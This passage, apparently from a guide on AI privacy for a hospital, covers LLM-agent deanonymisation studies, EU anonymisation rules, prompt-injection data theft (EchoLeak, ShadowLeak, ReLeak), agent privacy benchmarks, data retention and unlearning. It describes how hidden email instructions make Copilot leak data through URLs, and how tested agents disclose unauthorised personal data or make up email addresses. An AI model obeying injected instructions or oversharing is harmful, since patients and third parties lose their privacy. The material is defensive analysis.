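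Researchers demonstrated these weaknesses long before modern AI. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes two famous results. Latanya Sweeney showed around 2000 that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population. A few years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had published without names and matched them to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of each person's preferences.

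Experts had voiced doubts about anonymisation before these attacks, but according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), organisations took the risk seriously only after working demonstrations. Organisations now seem less willing to publish data that would do damage if someone re-identified it. The demonstrations could not help the people whose data was already public.

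### How language models changed the cost

Older deanonymisation attacks needed data organised in tables, or a skilled investigator with time to spare. Most people who wrote under a pseudonym were therefore fairly safe, because an investigator was unlikely to spend a day identifying an ordinary forum user.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, from their anonymised posts. The users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so their real names were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and links. An agent with web search then tried to work out who the person was. It named 226 users (67 per cent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Of the names it gave, 90 per cent were right. Each attempt cost between 1 and 4 dollars.

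The agents used the same clues that a good human investigator would use, but they cost so much less that an attacker can now afford to try to identify everyone.

The 67 per cent figure is probably far too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since someone who links an account to a LinkedIn page may never have cared about anonymity. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should apply better to other accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile.

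Another of their experiments is less affected by this bias because it compares two methods on the same people. Each method had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of the matches were correct, a method adapted from the Netflix attack found 0.1 per cent of the accounts, while a series of language models found 45.1 per cent. The models summarised the profiles, searched for similar ones and compared the best candidates.

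People are also much easier to identify when they reveal more. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit film fan's posts into two artificial accounts, then tried to match the accounts using only the films discussed. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3.1 per cent of the people who had mentioned one film in both accounts and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Removing details can therefore help even when it cannot make someone completely anonymous.

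### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

The best-documented failure to anonymise real text began on 4 December 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI. An AI system had conducted the interviews, 125 of which were with scientists. Anthropic had redacted some details, but the system had asked the scientists to describe a recent research project and had drawn out more about each project with follow-up questions.

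A day later, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Anthropic that some of the scientists were identifiable. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) outlines the attack. A model first picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. An agent with web search then looked for the publications, and Li checked its most confident answers by hand. The agent had found the right work for six of the 24, taking about four minutes and costing less than 50 cents per transcript. Some of these works were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search.

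Lermen and colleagues then tested their agent on 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people, but the researchers found that two of the names conflicted with details in the transcripts, which left nine.

Li later returned to the dataset with Jianing Wen to examine all 1,250 interviews in *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026). In the first pass, an agent gave a confident answer for 124 of them, but for 60 of these it had only found the published dataset. Wen and Li repeated the searches and kept a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews.

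These results are closer than they look. Li's six matches are a quarter of the transcripts attacked but only about 5 per cent of the 125 scientists. Scientists are also easier to find than most workers because they publish. None of the researchers had a list of true identities, so all three figures are for matches that were convincing but unconfirmed.

Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". As of 8 January 2026, it had clarified the dataset's description but done nothing more.

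Consent is a reasonable basis for publishing an interview, but it is unclear what these participants thought they were agreeing to. The script for the general workforce interviews included a promise that answers "won't be personally attributed to you", and Li notes that Anthropic has not published the full consent process. The advice was also hard for participants to follow, because in several of the interviews that Li identified, only the combination of answers revealed who the person was.

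### Testing defences with known identities

Researchers need to know people's true identities to measure how well a defence works. Wen and Li therefore built a test, AgentDoxx, using 822 people whose identities they knew because they had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions. A language model collected facts about each person from web pages that the person had linked to, then wrote an artificial interview in the style of Anthropic's interviews. Reviewers removed direct identifiers. Human judges who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

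Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of commercial and open-weight models, most with web search, and removed the forum's own pages from the search results. The five best configurations named the right person in 47 to 48.3 per cent of the interviews, and their average time per interview ranged from 41 seconds to a little over four minutes. Two of the five used open-weight models, which an attacker can run without any company monitoring them.

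The models also rated their confidence in their answers. When Wen and Li kept only the high-confidence answers, the share that was correct rose from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent for the six strongest configurations with search. An attacker with thousands of transcripts could therefore discard most of the wrong answers without checking them.

Blocking web search would not stop the attack. Three open-weight models, using only what they had learned in training, identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the people.

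To compare defences, Wen and Li took 143 transcripts and ran 12 configurations on several versions of each.

| Defence | Characters changed | Average success of the 12 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking names and paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing phrases that a model predicted attackers would use | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
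| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

Wen and Li tested masking only on transcripts in which at least one of the 12 configurations had already identified the person. After masking, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of them. This suggests that masking rarely protects people whom these models can already identify, but it does not show how often masking fails for people in general. Even without names, a job description, a project and a span of years can identify someone.

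False details worked better and defeated every attacker on 44 of the 143 transcripts. At least one attacker still succeeded on the other 99, sometimes because the editing had missed a passage that contained the same fact. Several models also detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept the candidate who matched everything else. False details can also harm other people, because when a model had the right person in its search results but chose somebody else, it usually named a specific, real-sounding individual.

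The privacy instruction had the lowest average, but it is the least useful to a publisher because an attacker can leave it out. Its effect also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named nobody, while Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it. Of the responses that withheld a name, 37 per cent came from models that had already retrieved it, and 58 per cent still described the person in some detail. One gave a research fellow's field, two institutions and unusual job title, which would be enough for a reader to identify the person.

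The 822 people had all put information about themselves online, so Wen and Li warn against treating their results as the risk to the general population. The risk also varied by occupation, and on average the configurations confidently identified 51 per cent of professors but 6 per cent of actors. An actor shares each film credit with a large cast, whereas a professor's university, subject and publications together usually fit one person. Many of the hospital's patients have less about them online than either group, although a local newspaper or a fundraising page may be enough to identify someone with a rare disease.

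### When the law treats data as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so the hospital has a strong incentive to decide that its data are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, issued draft guidance in July 2026 to update a 2014 opinion. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026), and the final text may differ from the draft.

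Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person, or if nobody can identify the person they relate to by means reasonably likely to be used. Distinguishing someone from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently counts as identifying them, even without a name.

Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts alone do not identify anyone, and the institute decides how to use them. Regulators should then judge the data from the institute's position, so the extracts may be anonymous for the institute even though the hospital can still identify the patients. But if the hospital sends coded records to a contractor, such as a cloud provider that trains a model on the hospital's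 behalf, the records are personal data for the contractor too, because the hospital can identify the patients.

A public release needs stronger anonymisation because some of its readers may be skilled at identifying people. The EDPB cites a case about a press release in which the EU's Court of Justice took account of investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average reader. By the same reasoning, a hospital that publishes transcripts today should assume that some readers will use a search-enabled agent to identify people in them, since doing so costs a few dollars and requires little skill.

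The draft offers three criteria for checking a dataset: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three can safely count as anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis. The five-row table shows why the EDPB wants all three. No patient has a unique combination of age and district, but someone could use the clinic's table to link Maria's records, and anyone can infer Walter's diagnosis.

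The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and asks regulators to decide case by case. Under its test for models, there must be only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. GPT-J-6B, which leaked hundreds of real email addresses, would have difficulty meeting this standard. A hospital that wants to call its own model anonymous would need evidence from extraction tests, because removing names from the training records would not be enough.

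The EU may still change the GDPR's definition of personal data, on which all this depends. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would add three sentences to the definition, as Millendorf explains in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. White reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, partly because of the consequences for pseudonymised data.

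The member states rejected that change in October and would instead add wording to clarify pseudonymisation and when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations have to wait for the European Parliament, and on 17 November the series *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. For now the existing definition applies, so the hospital would be unwise to prepare a release that is lawful only under the Commission's version.

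### Preparing a release

Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether agents can identify people in a dataset before publishing it, because publication can't be undone. The hospital is better placed to run this test than any of the researchers above, because it knows who its patients are and can check every identification an agent makes.

It should attack the exact files it plans to release, using several current models with web search and running each more than once, because different runs produce different searches. It should read the search records as well as the answers, because a model that declines to name Maria may still have found her. It should also check for wrong names, since a stranger blamed for something in a transcript is harmed too.

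The test itself can leak data. Sending patients' letters to a commercial model discloses them to its provider, and even a model on the hospital's own computers sends details from them to a search engine. The hospital could run an open-weight model locally and start with letters from volunteers who have agreed to the test. If the agents identify many of the volunteers, there is little point in testing everyone else's letters.

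Anonymisation that works now will not work indefinitely, because new information appears online and models improve. Li found one scientist's transcript about a project that was probably still under review, and expected the scientist to become easier to identify once the paper came out. Before any masking, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42 per cent of the people in the AgentDoxx sample, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95.1 per cent at its highest setting. The EDPB calls it good practice to reassess anonymised data periodically.

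Reassessment helps little if the hospital has already published the data on the web, because other people will have copies. This is the best argument for controlled access, in which approved researchers work on the hospital's computers under an agreement not to identify anyone, with no web search and no way to download whole records. The hospital can see what they do, and if a new model defeats its masking, it can withdraw the files or generalise them further. Wen and Li plan something similar for AgentDoxx. They have not released the transcripts or the identities, and are designing a hosted service where other researchers can run tests.

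Controlled access slows research and makes it harder for outsiders to check results. It also leaves the hospital with identifiable data that somebody could steal, so the hospital still needs to remove what researchers don't need. Publishing tables of totals may be reasonable if they contain no small groups. A publisher of letters or interviews should assume that masking names will not protect anyone whose life is well documented online.

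## Limiting the data a running system can reach

Even if a hospital keeps all patient data out of a model's training data, the model can still leak a patient's letter, because anything in the model's context can reappear in its answer. The context is the text the model reads before it writes an answer. It contains the user's prompt and often other material, such as documents retrieved by the software, notes saved from earlier conversations, the contents of the user's screen and the results of any tools the assistant has run.

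Leaks from the context are usually more exact than leaks from training data, because the model may not have memorised a given training record but can copy a document in its context word for word. Differentially private training doesn't protect data in the context, so the operator has to limit what enters the context and where the output can go.

### The three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out.

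The theft works because a model receives everything as one long sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's.

Removing an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted text, or its ability to send information out is enough to stop an attacker from stealing data through it. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instructions. An agent that can't send anything out may still find a secret and show it to the user, but the attacker never sees it.

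An agent's task often makes one of the three conditions unavoidable. Teaching slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that reviews code submitted by strangers. This agent has to read untrusted text, so the operator has to remove another condition by running it where it can read no passwords or where it has no network connection. Meta has turned this idea into an "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions in one session until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta's third condition also includes changing things, so the rule covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything.

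It is hard to be sure that an agent cannot leak data. Loading an image from a website sends a request to that site, and the request can carry stolen text in its address. Microsoft (2025) also warns of covert channels, where an attacker who can see whether the agent used a certain tool learns one bit of information each time.

Many companies sell filters that try to detect malicious instructions. Willison is suspicious of them because a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks still lets through an attacker who keeps rewording the request. Microsoft uses such filters but prefers defences that guarantee a particular attack will fail, and it counts fine-grained access controls among these.

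### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal this information by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse it in a paper also titled *EchoLeak*.

The email looked like ordinary business text but contained instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions and put confidential information into a web address. The employee's software would then contact that address automatically. Microsoft had defences against injected instructions, outside links and unapproved websites, but the researchers got past all of them.

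Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Before Aim published the research on 11 June, Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot using outside messages in some contexts. These options make Copilot less useful, since it may miss a relevant email from one of the user's customers.

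*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw similar to Copilot's that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users connected it to Gmail. The agent ran on the provider's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the victim's computer and company network might have shown no trace of the theft.

*SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a new Copilot flaw in June that took a single click to exploit. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more that required no clicks. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists three ways the data could leave: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. One of them got past a documented block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft had fixed all three flaws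 by 15 November, and the researchers who found them knew of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers still concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

Willison observes that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves. This is quick and leaves the product's features mostly intact, but a large product seems to have more such routes than its makers know about. Reducing what the assistant can read also limits the damage from the unknown routes.

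### An assistant that books a meeting

Suppose Nadia, a doctor, asks her email assistant to book a half-hour call next week with Samuel Cole, an engineer at a medical device company. The assistant needs to know when she is free and Samuel's email address. A typical default set-up would give it years of email, all her contacts, the files she can open, the full text of her calendar and permission to write to anyone.

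The hospital could narrow this access in five steps.

| Default access | Narrower access | What Nadia loses |
|---|---|---|
| All her files | None | She has to attach the agenda herself |
| Full calendar entries | Times marked free or busy | The assistant cannot tell a movable lunch from an operation |
| All contacts | A search that returns one address for one name | She has to choose if there are two Samuel Coles |
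| The whole mailbox | Replies to this invitation | The assistant cannot find the old email in which Samuel said he never takes calls on Fridays |
| Sending any message to anyone | Sending a standard invitation to the address she confirmed | She cannot have it add a friendly note or invite a colleague without another confirmation |

The first three steps take little effort, but they leave the assistant exposed to an attack like EchoLeak. The assistant could still read patients' letters in the mailbox, and a stranger could still email it instructions to forward them.

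The fourth step removes most of the private data and most of the untrusted text. Samuel's reply is still untrusted, because someone may have taken over his account. But if his reply contains malicious instructions, the assistant can reveal only Nadia's free times and a short exchange about a meeting.

The fifth step limits what the assistant can send out. If the invitation can contain only a choice among 32 free half-hours, it conveys at most five bits (2⁵ = 32). If the assistant still had access to the mailbox, an attacker could use those bits to learn the answers to five yes-or-no questions about a patient, but not to extract a letter. An attacker might get more by triggering many invitations, so the hospital should also limit their number.

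A simpler alternative is for the assistant to draft the invitation and Nadia to send it. Microsoft does this with email drafts in Outlook, where the user has to approve the text. It works well for one meeting, but somebody who approves 50 messages a day will probably stop reading them.

### Telling an agent not to look

The hospital could leave the assistant's access unchanged and instruct it to use only the data the task requires. This takes less work than changing permissions, and studies have found that such instructions help, though much less when the assistant is under pressure.

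*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with no attacker present. The agents carried out 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a site where programmers collaborate. Each task came with a conversation or document that mixed useful information with irrelevant private details. In one task, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change using a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. A separate model checked whether the agent had typed any private details.

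Five models from 2024, running in the benchmark's standard set-up, leaked sensitive information in 12 to 46 per cent of tasks. A Claude agent from the same year, with its own set-up, leaked in 10 per cent. The researchers then told the agents what counted as sensitive and showed them examples of careful reasoning. GPT-4o's leakage fell from 36 to 9 per cent, and its rate of completed tasks fell from 46 to 42 per cent. The instructions helped most with forum posts, where the number of tasks in which at least one model leaked fell from 89 of 96 to 18. They did not help with comments on code, where that number rose from 10 of 20 to 11.

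Models' answers to questions about privacy were a poor guide to what they would do. GPT-4o mini scored 89 per cent when the researchers asked whether it was acceptable to share the details, but kept them private in only 54 per cent of tasks. Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that such questioning overstates how well models protect privacy, but their comparison mistakenly lists task completion scores instead of privacy scores. With the right scores, the conclusion clearly holds for the two GPT-4o models, but the two Llama models scored higher on privacy in the tasks than in the questioning.

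*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, against a website that requested more information than it needed. The agents applied for jobs, returned purchases, booked travel and filled in medical forms. The user gave the agent a summary containing everything the task required except one item. The agent could find that item in records the user had not authorised it to use, such as the order history in a logged-in account. The website also suggested that extra details would speed up the process. It contained no hidden instructions, so a prompt injection filter would have had nothing to detect.

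Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37 per cent. When the summary for a return was complete, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed nothing about the user beyond what the task needed. When one item was missing, it scored 58 per cent on a scale that combines how many kinds of private information the agent submitted with how sensitive they were.

Strict instructions worked poorly. The researchers told agents which sources they could open and to leave a field blank if those sources did not contain the answer. Only 30 per cent of tasks then succeeded, and agents still disclosed something unauthorised in 77 per cent of the completed ones. Part of the drop in success probably comes from the experiment's design, because an agent that leaves a required field blank as instructed cannot submit a valid form. Checking each field just before submission worked much better, removing over 96 per cent of the unauthorised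 disclosures without reducing success any further. Such a check needs a rule for what information the task requires, which is easier to write for a returns form than for an open-ended request such as "sort out my travel".

Withholding information can also lead a model to invent it. In the job applications, three models lacked an email address and made one up in every run. If the search for Samuel's address fails, Nadia's assistant might guess one and invite a stranger, so it should have to stop and ask her. But in the travel bookings, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete, apparently because they had no missing item to work on and focused more on the website's suggestions.

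### How much of a prompt a model needs

Users can reduce the information a model receives by editing their prompts. If Nadia wants help with a letter to Maria Keane, software on her computer can replace Keane's name with a placeholder such as [NAME1], send the edited prompt, and restore the name in the answer.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how much personal detail can be removed from prompts before answers get worse. The study used 315 real user messages, each with at least three personal details, and 218 multiple-choice questions about medicine and law. A program could delete each detail, make it vaguer ("a city in the US" for New York) or keep it. It started with the most heavily edited version and restored details step by step until the answer passed a quality test. For the real messages, another model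 judged whether the answer was as good as the one to the original prompt.

For GPT-5, the program could delete 85.7 per cent of the details in the real messages and blur another 8.6 per cent, leaving 5.7 per cent intact. For the smallest of the nine models, with half a billion parameters, it could delete only 19.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 could answer the multiple-choice questions without 98 per cent of the details, but the researchers had kept only questions that all nine models could reliably answer, and an exam question rarely depends on a patient's name.

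Deleting details was also safer than blurring them. Working only from the edited prompts, two other models recovered 3 to 8 per cent of deleted details and 6 to 15 per cent of blurred ones, depending on the dataset. An agent with web search might recover more, as one did with the interview transcripts.

The program measures what is possible but does not protect anyone, because it has to send the original prompt to the model to get an answer for comparison. A practical tool would have to predict which details matter. When Zhou and colleagues asked the nine models to do this, the models mostly kept more than necessary. They tended to blur details they could have deleted, even after the researchers told them deletion protects better.

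### Permissions, memories and devices

An assistant that searches a hospital's documents should check the permissions of the person asking, so that a receptionist cannot use it to read psychiatric notes. This check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read everything that Copilot retrieved. Microsoft therefore lets organisations label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them. This protection depends on staff labelling the files correctly, and it stops the assistant from helping with the documents that take the most effort to read.

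Agents often act with their user's full login. A hospital can instead issue a credential that allows one kind of action for a short time, such as reading Nadia's free and busy times for ten minutes. If someone steals it the next day, it will have expired. But an attack through a malicious email can finish in seconds, so limiting what the credential allows matters more than limiting how long it lasts. Short-lived credentials can also interrupt long tasks, because the agent has to ask for new ones when they expire.

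Saved memory needs its own limits because it carries information from one task into another and can turn a single malicious instruction into a permanent one. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, that were meant to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These companies wanted publicity rather than data, but CoSnitch, a chain of Copilot flaws that Microsoft has since fixed, combined poisoned memory with data theft, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

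Keeping separate memories for different kinds of work limits both data leaks and planted instructions. If Nadia's assistant keeps one memory for travel and another for patients, a malicious hotel website cannot extract a patient's diagnosis or plant an instruction that takes effect when she writes a referral. However, she will sometimes have to tell the assistant the same thing twice. How long each memory should last is a separate decision.

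Filtering on the user's own device can remove sensitive information before any provider receives it. This is especially useful for assistants that watch a shared screen, where a password may appear without anyone typing it into a prompt. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) tested a filter on 480 artificial screens of the kind that technical support staff see. It removed 92 per cent of the readable secrets and personal details, compared with 58 per cent for Presidio, Microsoft's widely used tool. On types of screen that the designers had set aside for the final test, it removed 97 per cent but kept only 76 per cent of the text needed for the task, a loss that may well lead an assistant to give the wrong advice.

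A device can also run the entire model, so that no provider sees the prompt, but this does not by itself prevent data theft. A local agent that can read private files, read strangers' emails, and contact the internet still meets all three conditions for theft.

### The value of an assistant that knows its user

The main objection to all these limits is that people want an assistant because it knows a lot about them. With access to the whole mailbox, Nadia's assistant could avoid Fridays, see that the call is about a faulty pump and attach the right report. She could not have listed these facts in advance, because she had forgotten some of them.

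Zhou and colleagues answer part of this. They found that the best models could do without most of the personal details people had included. But they tested single prompts, and the details they counted were mostly names, places, dates and the like. They did not measure how much an assistant gains from years of correspondence, which may be a lot.

The assistant does not need all of its access at once. One session can search the mailbox and show Nadia what it found, but cannot send anything out. She picks the pump report and the note about Fridays, and a second session, which has no access to the mailbox, uses them to book the call. The first session might still read a malicious email and show her something misleading, so she has to check what she passes on. Working this way takes her perhaps half a minute longer than full automation.

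The objection also overlooks that Nadia's mailbox is full of other people's information, so the risk is not hers alone to accept. In Cheong and colleagues' travel-booking tests, in every booking they completed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 gave the pushy website every tracked detail about people other than the user. Those people had never dealt with the website. Similarly, Nadia's patients have not agreed to let her assistant weigh their privacy against her convenience.

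Some requests require the assistant to read everything. If Nadia asks which emails she has forgotten to answer this month, it has to read all of that month's emails, including any from an attacker. The hospital should then prevent data from leaving by blocking the assistant from sending messages, accessing the web, or including links or images in its answer. Because the assistant can't send anything, Nadia will have to open her mailbox to write the replies.

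## Setting limits on how long data is kept

Even an assistant with narrow access leaves copies of the data it handles. If Nadia asks it to improve one patient's letter, the letter may stay in a log for years. A retention limit is a fixed time after which the hospital must delete stored data. Its effect on how much a thief could take is easy to estimate.

Suppose N records arrive each day, the hospital keeps each one for R days, and an intruder goes unnoticed for d days. The intruder can then read about

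N × (R + d) records.

An intruder can take the records already stored when they break in, plus any added while they still have access. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant stores 10,000 prompts a day and an intruder has access for 60 days. Keeping prompts for a year would expose 4.25 million of them, while keeping them for 30 days would expose 900,000.

Of those 900,000 prompts, 600,000 arrive during the intrusion. No retention limit protects these, because an intruder who can watch the traffic can copy each prompt as it arrives. Detecting the intruder after 30 days instead of 60 would protect as many prompts as deleting every prompt immediately, since each day cut from either R or d saves 10,000 prompts. A retention limit works better against a thief who copies the database once and leaves. That thief gets only N × R records, so cutting R from 365 days to 30 reduces the loss by 92 per cent.

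Stored chats can leak. In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, although the logs went back only about three weeks. A year later, 404 Media reported that a researcher had been able to read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions on to other companies' models. A short limit on retention would have helped the app's users more than DeepSeek's, since a busy service can collect a million lines in days.

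### Finding every copy and deleting it

The hospital first has to find out what data it keeps and where, because a limit on the chat history doesn't cover data stored elsewhere. Nadia's letter may be in the assistant's chat history, an engineer's debugging log and last night's backup. The assistant may also have saved a note about it in memory, the search software may have turned it into an embedding, and somebody may have set it aside for the next round of training.

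Suppliers also hold copies of the data. OpenAI publishes how long it keeps API data and how zero data retention affects this. Zero data retention is a contractual promise that a provider will not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering a request.

| Copy at OpenAI | Default period | Does zero data retention remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Yes, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
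| Answers stored for later reference | 30 days | Yes |
| Encrypted cache of processed prompts | Up to 24 hours | No |
| Saved conversations | Until the customer deletes them | No |
| Search indexes built from documents | Until the customer deletes them, then 30 days | No |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or sets an expiry date | No |
| Data sent to outside tools | The outside company decides | No |

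*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, describes zero data retention as one name for several separate promises, each with its own conditions. A hospital with a zero data retention contract could still have years of letters stored at OpenAI because an engineer uploaded them to a search index.

Consumer apps often keep data for longer. ChatGPT keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then normally takes up to 30 days to erase it. Google's Gemini app has long kept chats for 18 months by default, and for up to three years if human reviewers have seen them. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for five years if they let it train on them and for 30 days if they do not. If a doctor pastes a letter into a personal account, these rules apply to it instead of the hospital's contract.

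Next, the hospital sets a retention period for each purpose. A single period for everything would have to be as long as the longest any purpose requires. The hospital might need the text of prompts for 30 days to investigate misuse and complaints. Advice that affected a patient's treatment belongs in the medical record, which has its own legal retention period, so the hospital does not need to keep the chat to preserve that advice.

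Access logs, which record who opened which file and when, should usually be kept longer than the text. An investigator who has only 30 days of access logs cannot tell how an intruder got in 60 days ago or which patients to warn. The hospital could keep these logs for a year and leave the letters out of them.

Staff who have to delete records by hand will forget, so software should give each record an expiry date when it creates the record, delete it on that date and raise an alarm if the deletion fails. Backups can keep data past that date. If the hospital deletes prompts after 30 days but keeps each backup for 90, a prompt can survive for 120 days. In the example, the exposure doubles to 1.8 million if an intruder reaches the backups. Old backups are awkward to edit, but engineers can encrypt each month's prompts with a separate key and destroy the key when those prompts expire. This makes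 the prompts unreadable in every backup, as long as nobody has backed up the key.

Finally, the hospital tests whether these limits work. A tester can invent a patient with a distinctive name, send a letter about her through the assistant, and search for the name after the retention period ends. The search should cover a restored backup and the suppliers' systems. The tester should also ask the assistant about the patient, because its memory may still contain her details.

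### Deleting a record from a trained model

Deleting a person's letter from the training set does not change a model that has already learned from it. Training spreads the letter's influence over many parameters, mixed with the influence of other people's letters, and nobody can identify which parameters hold it. If the model has memorised a passage, an attacker may be able to extract it for as long as a copy of the model exists.

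The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the letter. A hospital that fine-tuned someone else's model may be able to afford this, because the parent model was not trained on the letter and the hospital can repeat only the fine-tuning. A company that trained a large model from scratch cannot realistically start again for one person.

Machine unlearning methods try to remove a record's influence with less computation than retraining the whole system. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021) proposes dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. When someone asks for deletion, engineers retrain only the model trained on that person's record. With 40,000 patients in 20 parts, one request means retraining on about 2,000 records. But if 20 patients chosen at random ask in the same month, their records will fall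 in about 13 of the 20 parts, and most of the saving disappears. Each model also learns from fewer patients, which probably reduces accuracy most for rare diseases.

This method removes the record, whereas most methods for large language models only approximate removal, for example by training the finished model a little further so that it gets worse at reproducing the unwanted text. The model may still contain that text in a recoverable form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) by storing the parameters of such models with fewer bits, a routine step for running a model on cheaper hardware. With methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this step and 83 per cent after it. Those methods had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding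 mostly undid the change.

More recent work suggests leaving material out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of models' original training data. Teaching the subject to these models afterwards was far harder than teaching it to models whose safeguards were added after training. The study dealt with dangerous knowledge rather than personal data, but the difficulty is similar.

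Unlearning can still be worthwhile when a company must quickly stop a public chatbot from repeating someone's address. But it does not change copies of the model that other people have already downloaded, and the model may still infer the address. An attacker who has versions of the model from before and after unlearning may even learn something by comparing them.

The hospital can avoid much of the problem by keeping letters in a searchable database, where they can be deleted, instead of training the model on them. For records it does need for training, it can log which records it used to train each version of the model, then retrain from the parent model every six months and destroy the old version. A deleted record may then remain in the model for up to six months, which the hospital should count as part of the retention period.

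### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

A hospital that uses a commercial model can bring R at the provider close to nothing by choosing zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also promises that staff cannot review the customer's content and that the company will not train on it unless the customer agrees. But zero data retention makes some attacks very hard to detect, a serious drawback that the leading AI companies ran into in 2026.

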